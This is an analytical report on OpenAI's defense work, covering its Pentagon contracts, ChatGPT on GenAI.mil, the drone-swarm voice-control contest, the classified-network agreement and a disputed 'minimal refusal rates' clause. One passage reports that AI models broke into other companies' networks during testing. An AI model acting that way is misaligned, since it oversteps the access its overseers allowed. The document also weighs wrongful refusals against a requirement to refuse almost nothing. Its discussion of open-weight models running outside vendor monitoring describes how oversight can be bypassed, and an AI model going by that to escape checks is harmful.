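The Defense Department gave OpenAI its first large contract on 16 June 2025, six months after the Anduril announcement. The contract had a ceiling of $200 million, but the department committed just under $2 million at signing, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). By the end of March 2026, that sum had risen by only one dollar, to $1,999,999, according to HigherGov, a site that republishes federal contract records. By then the department had also moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027. It may also have paid OpenAI through agreements that don't appear in this record.

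The Pentagon and OpenAI described the work differently. In its award notice, the Pentagon asked for prototypes "in both warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" roughly means office work. OpenAI gave three examples: improving health care for service members and their families, analyzing data on programs and purchases, and cyber defense. Both descriptions could be accurate, but OpenAI's examples did not suggest warfighting. An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that all uses had to follow the company's usage policy, including its ban on developing or using weapons.

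In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced contracts with the same ceiling as OpenAI's for three of its competitors: Anthropic, Google and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The public learned more about all four contracts in September 2026, after The Intercept sued the government for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies agreed to exchange information with the military and to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decision-making. The Pentagon blacked out much of the text, so it's still hard to tell what OpenAI built.

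The contracts also called for the companies to predict what dangers their future models might pose. Heidy Khlaaf, who criticized the Anduril deal in 2024, called this a conflict of interest and said independent assessors should do the work, according to a passage republished in AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. She also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing. The Pentagon probably needs the companies' help, because they see new models first. But it would be unwise to rely on their forecasts alone, since a company that hopes to sell its next model has a reason to play down the risks.

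A smaller contract attracted almost no attention. In October 2025 US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, gave OpenAI a one-year contract worth $3.5 million for "AI platform training", according to HigherGov. The public description gives no more detail, but this probably means teaching staff to use AI tools. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* describes it as OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government. Cyber Command committed the full amount at once, so the contract was worth more in committed money than the better-known one with the $200 million ceiling.

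### ChatGPT on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the department's internal platform for AI tools. It opened on 9 December 2025 with a military version of Google's Gemini, and staff found out from a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI". People in at least one Army office wondered whether hackers had sent the pop-up, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. The platform had passed one million users by February (Department of War, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*), when the department announced that it would add ChatGPT. By the end of August, it had 1.7 million users.

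ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, launched on 31 August 2026, nearly seven months after the announcement. The Department of War approved it for unclassified work, including work with sensitive information. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists tasks such as summarizing policy documents, reviewing contracts and writing reports. The software runs in a government cloud, and OpenAI says it doesn't use the data to train its public or commercial models.

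This is mostly office software. A crew defending a base could not put classified radar tracks or intelligence warnings into it, though the crew's trainers might use it to write up an unclassified exercise. The promise about training data is more specific than anything OpenAI and Anduril published about Anduril's drone data in 2024.

### Voice control for drone swarms

Since the Anduril deal, the closest OpenAI is known to have come to weapons is through the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge, a contest the military opened on 13 January 2026 with up to $100 million in awards. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), competitors must build software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch-based instructions into actions by a fleet of uncrewed vehicles from any manufacturer. Companies that fail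 a stage of the contest are eliminated.

A month later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had partnered with two defense technology companies the Pentagon had selected. Two unnamed people familiar with the plans said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' voice commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targets. DroneDJ (2026) describes this as the "mission control" part of a bid led by Applied Intuition. OpenAI made no bid of its own and would supply only an open-weight model and help installing it, according to StartupTalky's *OpenAI Selected for Voice-Control Technology in US Drone Swarm Challenge*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

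OpenAI said the work complied with its usage policy. Some defense officials wanted generative AI limited to translation. Several told Bloomberg that they worried about building it into weapons and said it should not control how the drones behave (summarized in The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*).

But translating an order can involve many decisions. The model has almost nothing to decide if a commander says, "Send drone 4 to the north gate," while an order such as "Stop those trucks before they reach the bridge" requires a person or software to work out which trucks, how many drones to send and whether "stop" means block, warn or destroy. The contest's organizers asked for the second kind of order. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs one of the offices running it, said he wanted people to command in plain language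 that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". Michael Dodd, a senior official at the Defense Innovation Unit, said the new software would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of the vehicles.

OpenAI could keep its role narrow if the model only filled in a form and other software or a person chose the targets. The commander would also need to see the completed form before anything moved. Public accounts don't describe the design in enough detail to tell whether it works this way.

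Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google, by contrast, held an internal ethics review and then told the government on 11 February that it was leaving the contest, even though its entry had been among the successful ones. Google also gave an official reason, so the ethics review may not have been decisive. SpaceX's xAI was competing too, despite Elon Musk's earlier opposition to new tools for killing people.

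The department announced on 19 November 2026 that it had moved the program forward (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). It's unclear whether OpenAI's partners are still competing.

### The agreement for classified networks

The Pentagon had also been trying to extend its 2025 AI contracts to classified networks, which led to a public fight with Anthropic. Anthropic wanted explicit bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon offered terms that included some of Anthropic's wording, but the company thought those terms would let the department set the restrictions aside when it saw a need, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026).

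On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March, and in late August a judge ruled that the department had made the designation unlawfully, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports.

Altman announced OpenAI's own agreement within hours of Hegseth's declaration. OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and it opposed the designation of Anthropic. Altman later conceded that the timing "just looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

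OpenAI published a detailed explanation the next day. It set three "red lines" and quoted the parts of the contract that it thought most relevant. The contract wording is often weaker than the red line it is meant to protect:

| Subject | OpenAI's red line | What the published contract text rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; since 2 March, also deliberate surveillance using bought data |
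| Autonomous weapons | No directing autonomous weapons | Directing them independently where existing rules require human control |
| Other decisions | No high-stakes automated decisions | Taking over decisions that existing rules reserve for a person |

Apart from these exclusions, the Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes".

OpenAI responds to the gap by saying that the contract is only one of several protections. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI controls what it calls the safety stack, meaning the models' safety training and the software that checks how people use them. The stack includes classifiers that OpenAI can update when it finds new kinds of misuse. The company says it is not supplying "guardrails off" models or putting any models on edge devices.

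OpenAI also says it will keep engineers and safety researchers with security clearances "in the loop". This appears to mean that they will help the government and improve the safeguards over time, not that they will approve each use.

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. That would be a serious step for any supplier, and what happened to Anthropic probably makes it harder.

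On 2 March, after three days of criticism, OpenAI published an amendment on surveillance. The original text covered Americans' "private information", which arguably left out location records and other data that anyone can buy from a broker. The amendment bars deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans and explicitly covers commercially acquired data, which SiliconANGLE (2026) considered one of its most important changes. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement.

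OpenAI was also working for Cyber Command at the time. The exclusion wouldn't obviously cover that work, because Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency. But it is closely related to the NSA, and Paul Nakasone, an OpenAI board member, once led both at the same time.

### What the contract adds to existing rules

Critics argued that the agreement mostly required the military to follow rules it already had. According to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, OpenAI's contract permits a form of surveillance or a weapon if it is legal and fits Pentagon policy, while Anthropic wanted a ban whether or not it met those conditions. Neither company has published its full contract, so this comparison rests on excerpts and public statements.

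The criticism is strongest on weapons. The contract bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires appropriate human judgment but doesn't require a person to approve each shot. *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, concludes that the clause apparently allows other uses of the models in autonomous weapons.

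The directive permits counter-drone systems that fire under supervision at staffed bases. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that no rule "requires human control" of each engagement there, so the contract would allow an OpenAI model to pick the targets. OpenAI could reply that a supervisor who can stop the system is a form of human control, and that its red line forbids the use anyway. Only the red line is clear on this point, and OpenAI has published no contract language that repeats it.

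A second objection is that the government could change the policies the contract relies on. In *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026), Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said nothing OpenAI had released would prevent this. OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen the limits on its models.

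The published text only partly supports OpenAI here. A sentence about testing gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, which suggests that the parties had a fixed version in mind. But the clause on human control gives no date, and no sentence in the excerpts generally prevents later rule changes from applying. The unpublished part of the contract may include such a sentence. The question became practical in June 2026, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive.

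The agreement now restricts surveillance more than the law does. Jain pointed out on 2 March that the government may legally buy large amounts of data about Americans and have AI analyze it. The amendment OpenAI announced that evening appears to forbid this if the purpose is to track Americans. But former officials doubted the new wording, particularly the word "intentionally", according to The Intercept (2026). If analysts collecting foreigners' messages also pick up some from Americans, the government could call any surveillance of those Americans unintentional.

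Excluding the intelligence agencies also leaves gaps, because military units do similar work under different legal authority. Jain said a ban on intelligence-agency work would narrow the possible uses but not solve the problem.

The critics were therefore mostly right about the original wording. The amendment addressed some of their objections on surveillance, but OpenAI has announced no similar amendment on weapons. For weapons, the real additions to existing rules are technical: the cloud, the classifiers and OpenAI's control over both. The excerpts don't settle what happens if a classifier blocks a use that is lawful but crosses a red line. The Pentagon could argue that it has a right to use the AI for "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI could argue that it has full discretion over its safeguards.

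On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to use AI from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, on classified systems. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the department had disclosed no meaningful information about contractual guardrails (Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*). Without seeing the contracts, outsiders can't tell whether the other companies got the terms that OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer everyone, or whether OpenAI's terms are still the ones it published.

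### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

One of the documents that The Intercept obtained suggests that the Pentagon wanted more control over those safeguards. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the document, labeled P00003, is an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract and calls for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that the model would rarely decline to do what a user asked.

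The military has a legitimate reason to want AI models that refuse fewer requests. Companies train commercial models to be careful with questions about explosives and weapons, which are ordinary subjects for soldiers. A counter-drone assistant that refused to discuss an incoming drone's warhead would be useless and possibly dangerous.

But "minimal" is a poor way to write that requirement. Suppose soldiers send a model 1,000 requests, of which 990 are acceptable. The model wrongly refuses 50 of those and correctly refuses 9 of the other 10. Better training might cut the wrongful refusals to 10 without changing the correct ones, which would reduce total refusals from 59 to 19. But the model could reach the minimum, zero, only by answering the 10 unacceptable requests too. Separate targets for the two kinds of refusal would avoid this problem. The Pentagon redacted much of the document, so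 other parts of it may qualify the phrase.

OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the phrase was in the final contract. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document appeared to be an early draft from the Pentagon. He said OpenAI had rejected the wording, the Pentagon had agreed to remove it, and OpenAI had never agreed to such a requirement. 凤凰网's *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026) reports that Pentagon spokesman Jacob Bliss said the phrase was not in any current contract with OpenAI. Bliss's denial is narrower than Evans's because it does not rule out that an earlier contract contained the phrase.

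There is some evidence on the other side. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for only final, signed documents and no drafts, and none of the files it received is marked as a draft. A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to version P00003 that day.

When The Intercept asked whether the text with the refusal clause was final, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed it was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the actual contract.

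A mix-up is plausible, since two drafts of the same update could easily carry the same label, and the signature page could belong to the later one. But the lawyer's first answer was an official confirmation, and the Pentagon withdrew it without producing the version it says is correct. Releasing the signed text, with redactions if needed, would probably settle the question.

The Pentagon evidently wanted the clause at some point, since OpenAI says the department proposed it. Even if OpenAI signed it on 6 February, the agreement for classified networks, which came three weeks later, might have replaced those terms. OpenAI says it keeps full control of its safeguards under the later agreement.

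### What these limits mean for drone defense

An OpenAI model could reach a counter-drone crew in at least three ways, each with different limits:

| Route | Where the model runs | Known limits | What OpenAI can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's classified-network agreement | Cloud only | The red lines and published contract text | Requests that pass through its safety software |
| The Anduril partnership | Undisclosed | OpenAI's 2024 statements that the work is defensive | Undisclosed |
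| An open-weight model | Anywhere, including on a computer at the base | The model's license and any terms a partner accepts | Only what the user shares |

The published text is unclear on whether the ban on edge devices covers work done through Anduril. OpenAI wrote that it was not deploying models on edge devices as part of its agreement with the Department of War, and it referred to the cloud deployment "covered in our contract", but it did not mention Anduril. Read literally, the limit applies only to that contract.

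OpenAI's limits have not always applied when the military used its models through another company. In 2023, the Pentagon tried the models through a Microsoft service that was not subject to the same policies, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*. Anduril's agreement with OpenAI could likewise be looser than the Pentagon's, or it could be stricter.

Which agreement applies would depend on how Lattice reached the OpenAI model, even though the operator would see the same summary either way. If Lattice sent a question through the Pentagon's own classified account, the Pentagon would be the user and its contract should apply. If Anduril bought access from OpenAI and built the model into Lattice, the two companies' private agreement would apply.

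OpenAI's reasoning applies to Anduril whatever the contract covers. Models on edge devices could be used in autonomous lethal weapons no matter who signed the contract, and Anduril makes autonomous weapons. It would be odd for OpenAI to forbid edge deployment to the Pentagon and allow it to a Pentagon supplier, but OpenAI hasn't publicly ruled out doing so.

If the limit does apply, it would hurt small outposts most, because attackers can jam their link to the cloud during a raid. Suppose the link works 99% of the time. If raids came at random, the crew would lose the model in one raid out of 100. But if attackers jam the link in half of their raids, the crew will be without the model in at least half of them, however reliable the link is otherwise. A large base with a buried cable would be much less vulnerable to jamming. It might also have its own server room, but it's unclear whether that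 would count as cloud or edge, because OpenAI's published text doesn't define the boundary.

Keeping the model in the cloud would not by itself stop it from directing weapons. OpenAI says fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment." That argument is fairly convincing for a drone that flies out of radio contact, but much less so for interceptors at a fixed site with a good connection. A model that responds in a few seconds could choose targets from a distant data center, and Lattice could pass its choices to the launcher. Bloomberg also notes that cloud networks can run automated decision systems, but says they are easier to cut off if something goes wrong. This is a real advantage if someone notices the problem in time.

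The cloud-only limit barely applies to open-weight models. OpenAI released two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025 under a standard open-source license that doesn't forbid military use. The smaller has about 21 billion parameters, so at half a byte each it needs roughly 10 GB of memory, which a good desktop computer can provide. Anduril could retrain it on drone data and run it offline at a base without telling OpenAI, which couldn't see the requests or switch the model off.

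The drone-swarm contest suggests that this route is more than theoretical. DroneDJ points out that the drones need to do much of their computing onboard because jamming is common on battlefields. AI CERTs, a training company's site and a fairly weak source, reports that the organizers require the software to work while disconnected. An open-weight model would meet that requirement, unlike a cloud-only one. OpenAI was reportedly supplying a model that could run in the field in the same month that it told the public that keeping its models out of the field was an important safeguard.

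These positions don't strictly conflict, because the second commitment covers only one contract and OpenAI's most capable models. Open-weight models are usually weaker, so keeping the best models in the cloud still limits what a weapon could do with OpenAI's technology. But the smaller model doesn't need to be highly capable to turn a spoken order into a command or rank a dozen drones.

If Anduril used an open-weight model, the useful limits would have to be in the software around it. Lattice could accept commands from the model to move a camera but reject any command to launch an interceptor, much as ordinary code enforced the boundary in Ramos Silva and Burke's simulated flights. Anduril would control that code, though, so OpenAI would have to rely on Anduril not to change it.

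## What was the partnership worth to each company?

Neither company has disclosed the financial terms, so outsiders can't tell what the partnership was worth or whether either company paid the other. Anduril might have paid for OpenAI's models and engineers' time, OpenAI might have paid for Anduril's drone data, or the two might have traded one for the other without payment. Any estimate has to rely on the contracts around the deal, the companies' finances and what each company stood to gain besides money.

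### The edge data contract

The most likely source of money was the $100 million Pentagon contract for "edge data integration" that Anduril won the day before the OpenAI announcement. Defense One suggested the contract and the partnership might be connected, but neither company has confirmed it.

The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Dec. 3, 2024* (2024) lists the contract as a fixed-amount agreement, with $33 million committed at signing. It estimates completion in November 2028, nearly four years later, although Anduril called the agreement a three-year one. The money pays for expanding a data mesh, a network in which machines pass data directly to one another rather than through a central hub. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (2024) had spent three years testing a prototype with American and allied units, mainly to get older systems to share data.

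Anduril's announcement gives some support to Defense One's guess. In the text reprinted in ASDNews' *CDAO Awards Anduril Production Agreement to Deliver Edge Data Mesh* (2024), Anduril said that partners could connect "partner-developed, generative AI capabilities at the edge" and listed control of "counter-autonomous systems" as a possible use. Both details fit OpenAI, a partner that made generative AI and was working on counter-drone systems. A day later, Anduril's spokesperson told Defense One that OpenAI's tools would join the same product, the Lattice mesh network.

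But the mesh was open to any company's software, and the Pentagon didn't mention OpenAI. The phrase "at the edge" also doesn't fit OpenAI well, because its leading models apparently ran only in the cloud at the time. Most likely, OpenAI's models could have used data from the mesh, but that doesn't mean the contract paid for them.

Even if the contract did pay for them, OpenAI's share was probably small. If OpenAI received 10% of the $100 million, spread over four years, that would be $2.5 million a year, or about 0.05% of its annualized revenue at the time.

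Charging for use might not have brought in much more. If a summary cost one cent and each base requested one every ten seconds, day and night, a base would spend about $31,500 a year. A hundred bases would spend about $3.2 million. The price and number of bases are invented, but OpenAI would need far more bases or far more expensive requests for drone defense to become a significant business.

### Why a ceiling is not income

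Headline figures for military contracts are usually ceilings, and the government may never spend most of the money. The Pentagon committed only about 1% of OpenAI's $200 million at signing, and the Army isn't obliged to spend Anduril's full $20 billion, as Mathews points out.

A company can also lose money on a contract, especially when the price is fixed. Mathews gives the example of Boeing, which agreed to develop a tanker aircraft for the Air Force for between $4.4 billion and $4.9 billion, then ran into technical problems and absorbed more than $7 billion in losses. Anduril couldn't lose anywhere near that much on a $100 million software agreement, but a much smaller overrun could still wipe out its profit.

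*The rise of the military-technology complex*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted more than $5.8 billion earmarked in the last fiscal year for nine AI companies' work with the Pentagon. That is about 0.6% of the Pentagon's budget of nearly $1 trillion. The combined spending ceilings were much higher than the amount earmarked.

### What military money means to OpenAI

When OpenAI won its Pentagon contract in June 2025, its annualized revenue was $10 billion, up from $5.5 billion in December 2024, according to Kundu, in *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*. Annualized revenue, or a run rate, takes the revenue of a recent period and projects it over a year. A company that earned $1 billion last month would have a run rate of $12 billion. The contract's ceiling therefore came to:

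$200 million / $10 billion = 0.02, or 2%

By the end of November 2026, OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports from a Wall Street Journal story. The same ceiling now comes to:

$200 million / $50 billion = 0.004, or 0.4%

Both percentages overstate the contract's share of revenue, because they compare one year's revenue with a ceiling that now covers two years and include money the Pentagon may not spend. The roughly $2 million on record as committed equals 0.02% of the June 2025 run rate and 0.004% of the latest one.

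Run rates are also informal, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* gives a firmer figure, which the company reported to investors for the third quarter of 2026. Four such quarters would total $40 billion, and the ceiling would be 0.5% of that. By either measure, military work is a very small part of OpenAI's business.

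The contract's $200 million ceiling is also small next to OpenAI's spending and advertising revenue. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, or about $123 million a day, so the full $200 million would last about 39 hours. According to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), advertising in ChatGPT already has a run rate of $3 billion, which is 15 times the contract's ceiling. In December 2026, when reporters asked about slowing growth, OpenAI pointed to advertising and cybersecurity, not defense.

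Lockheed Martin, an established weapons maker, gets 92.5% of its revenue from government contracts, according to Dubach, a blogger who cites the company's 2024 results. OpenAI, by contrast, could lose every military customer with little effect on its finances. So if OpenAI accepted terms it disliked, immediate revenue is unlikely to have been the main reason.

### Anduril's growth

Military money matters far more to Anduril, which counts the Defense Department among its largest customers. The company is private and doesn't publish full accounts, so these figures come from press reports:

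| Year | Revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $1.1 billion, inferred from the 2025 figure | $14 billion in August |
| 2025 | $2.2 billion | $30.5 billion in June |
| 2026 | No full-year figure yet | $61 billion in May, about $90 billion in October |

Anduril's 2024 valuation comes from Meyer (2024), *Microsoft’s new alliance and Anduril’s sky-high $14 billion valuation show defense tech*. Its 2025 valuation comes from 中财网 (2026), *Anduril拟以千亿估值融资 国防科技受追捧*, which also reports that revenue doubled that year. Dina (2026), *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*, gives the 2026 figures and the 2025 revenue. The doubling implies revenue of about $1.1 billion in 2024, half the 2025 figure.

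The $90 billion valuation comes from an offer that let current and former employees sell up to about $1.3 billion of their own shares, so the sale brought Anduril no new money. In July the company had been discussing a funding round that would value it at about $100 billion, according to *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* (Jeans and Wang, 2026).

The edge data contract was worth $100 million over four years, a meaningful sum for a company of Anduril's size. That is $25 million a year, or a little over 2% of Anduril's estimated 2024 revenue.

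Anduril's valuation has grown faster than its sales, from about 28 times the previous year's revenue in June 2025 to about 41 times by October 2026. Investors are paying mostly for contracts they expect Anduril to win later, so publicity could be worth more to the company than a modest contract. If the OpenAI partnership had raised Anduril's June 2025 valuation by even 1%, it would have added $305 million.

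No one can check whether the partnership raised Anduril's valuation. Anduril had no public share price that could show investors' reaction when the companies announced the deal in December 2024, and its reported valuations before and after the deal are ten months apart. Many other things could explain the rise, including investment in the whole industry. Venture capital for defense technology passed $12 billion in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Anduril's valuation also kept rising while the partnership had no visible results, which suggests that investors cared more about the company's other work.

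OpenAI's valuation rose even more in dollars. It was $157 billion in December 2024, according to Nusca (2024), in *Palantir, Anduril, SpaceX, OpenAI could partner to bid for U.S. defense contracts*. Two years later, OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles*. A drone-defense project can't account for much of that increase.

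### Benefits besides money

The companies named some benefits themselves, and observers have inferred others:

| Possible benefit | Who gains | What the companies state | What is inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data on drones | OpenAI | The models "will be trained on" Anduril's library | That OpenAI could keep or reuse what it learned |
| Government customers | OpenAI | The partnership should give the Pentagon access to leading AI | That OpenAI wanted to sell more to the government |
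| Political standing | OpenAI | Nothing directly | That the deal pleased officials |
| AI expertise | Anduril | Schimpf said the deal gave access to OpenAI's "world-class expertise" | How much help Anduril needed |
| Publicity | Anduril | Nothing directly | That a link to ChatGPT's maker impressed investors and buyers |

Anduril's years of radar tracks and engagement records could have been valuable to OpenAI because such data is hard to find elsewhere. Their value would depend on whether OpenAI could use them outside the project, and Anduril had good reasons to refuse. Some of the data may have been sensitive, and Anduril would probably not want to improve a model that its competitors could also buy.

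In the press release, which ASDNews carried, Altman said the partnership would help "the national security community understand and responsibly use this technology". He was describing a public benefit, but also what a company does when it introduces a product to new customers. Defense One inferred that OpenAI was looking beyond consumers, and Bloomberg Law described the deal as OpenAI's most significant push yet into defense.

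Six months later, OpenAI had its own Pentagon contract. The partnership may have helped by showing officials that OpenAI was willing to do military work, but it wasn't necessary, because Google and xAI won contracts with the same maximum value without a comparable deal with Anduril. OpenAI also had other government connections. It already worked with the Air Force, NASA and the Treasury, and Microsoft and Palantir had been offering its models to military customers since August 2024.

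Any gain in political standing is harder to assess. The companies announced the deal four weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election, and their warning about losing an AI race to China suited the incoming administration. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told the Bulletin that leading AI companies have gained influence over national security policy, partly by presenting too much regulation as a security risk. The press release fits that pattern, but OpenAI's competitors made similar arguments. The companies the Bulletin studied also sought influence more directly through defense lobbying, increasing their spending on it from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade.

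The partnership also hurt OpenAI's reputation, at least among the employees who objected to working with a weapons maker. Anduril faced little risk to its reputation because it had always been open about making weapons.

The most concrete benefit for Anduril is the expertise Schimpf mentioned. A company can rent a model without a partnership, so the partnership would mainly be useful if OpenAI's engineers helped adapt the model or OpenAI permitted uses that an ordinary customer couldn't count on. OpenAI's policy on weapons was uncertain enough that permission alone might have been worth something.

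### Rival deals and the plan to bid together

OpenAI was one of several AI developers that turned to the military in late 2024. In early November Meta said that US defense agencies and their contractors, including Anduril, could use Llama, its family of open-weight models. Within days Anthropic said it would supply its Claude models to defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon.

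These offers probably weakened OpenAI's bargaining position. Anduril could have run Llama on its own hardware without paying for each request, so OpenAI had to offer better models, more help or a better-known name. OpenAI also had a reason to hurry, because agencies that built their tools around Claude might be slow to switch. Anthropic's early start gave it no lasting security, however, since in February 2026 Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products.

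Anduril had other partners too. That December, it connected Lattice to Palantir's AI Platform, which processes data in the cloud. Later that month, *Palantir partners with leading defence and tech companies to win US government* (2024), a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times, reported that Palantir and Anduril were talking to about a dozen companies about bidding together for government work, including SpaceX, OpenAI, the ship builder Saronic and the data company Scale AI. They wanted to take business from established contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Boeing, and planned to announce agreements as early as January 2025.

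The Financial Times report relied on unnamed sources. Anduril, OpenAI and Scale AI declined to comment, and the other three named companies didn't respond. The report presented the OpenAI–Anduril partnership as one of those already in place among the group's expected members. If the report was right, part of the partnership's value to OpenAI may have been a place in the group and access to companies that had been winning Pentagon contracts for years.

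There is no public sign that the consortium formed or submitted a bid. In a press release, Anduril and Palantir described "technological infrastructure" for military AI. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of military spending, treated the release as the announcement of the consortium, but it isn't evidence that a dozen companies had agreed to bid together.

The members may have stopped needing one another. OpenAI won its own Pentagon contract in June 2025. Palantir signed an Army agreement that year with a ceiling of $10 billion, and Anduril signed its own in March 2026. Some members still cooperate, such as Palantir and Anduril on the Army's new command network, while others became competitors. OpenAI's partners competed against SpaceX's xAI in the 2026 contest to control drone swarms by voice.
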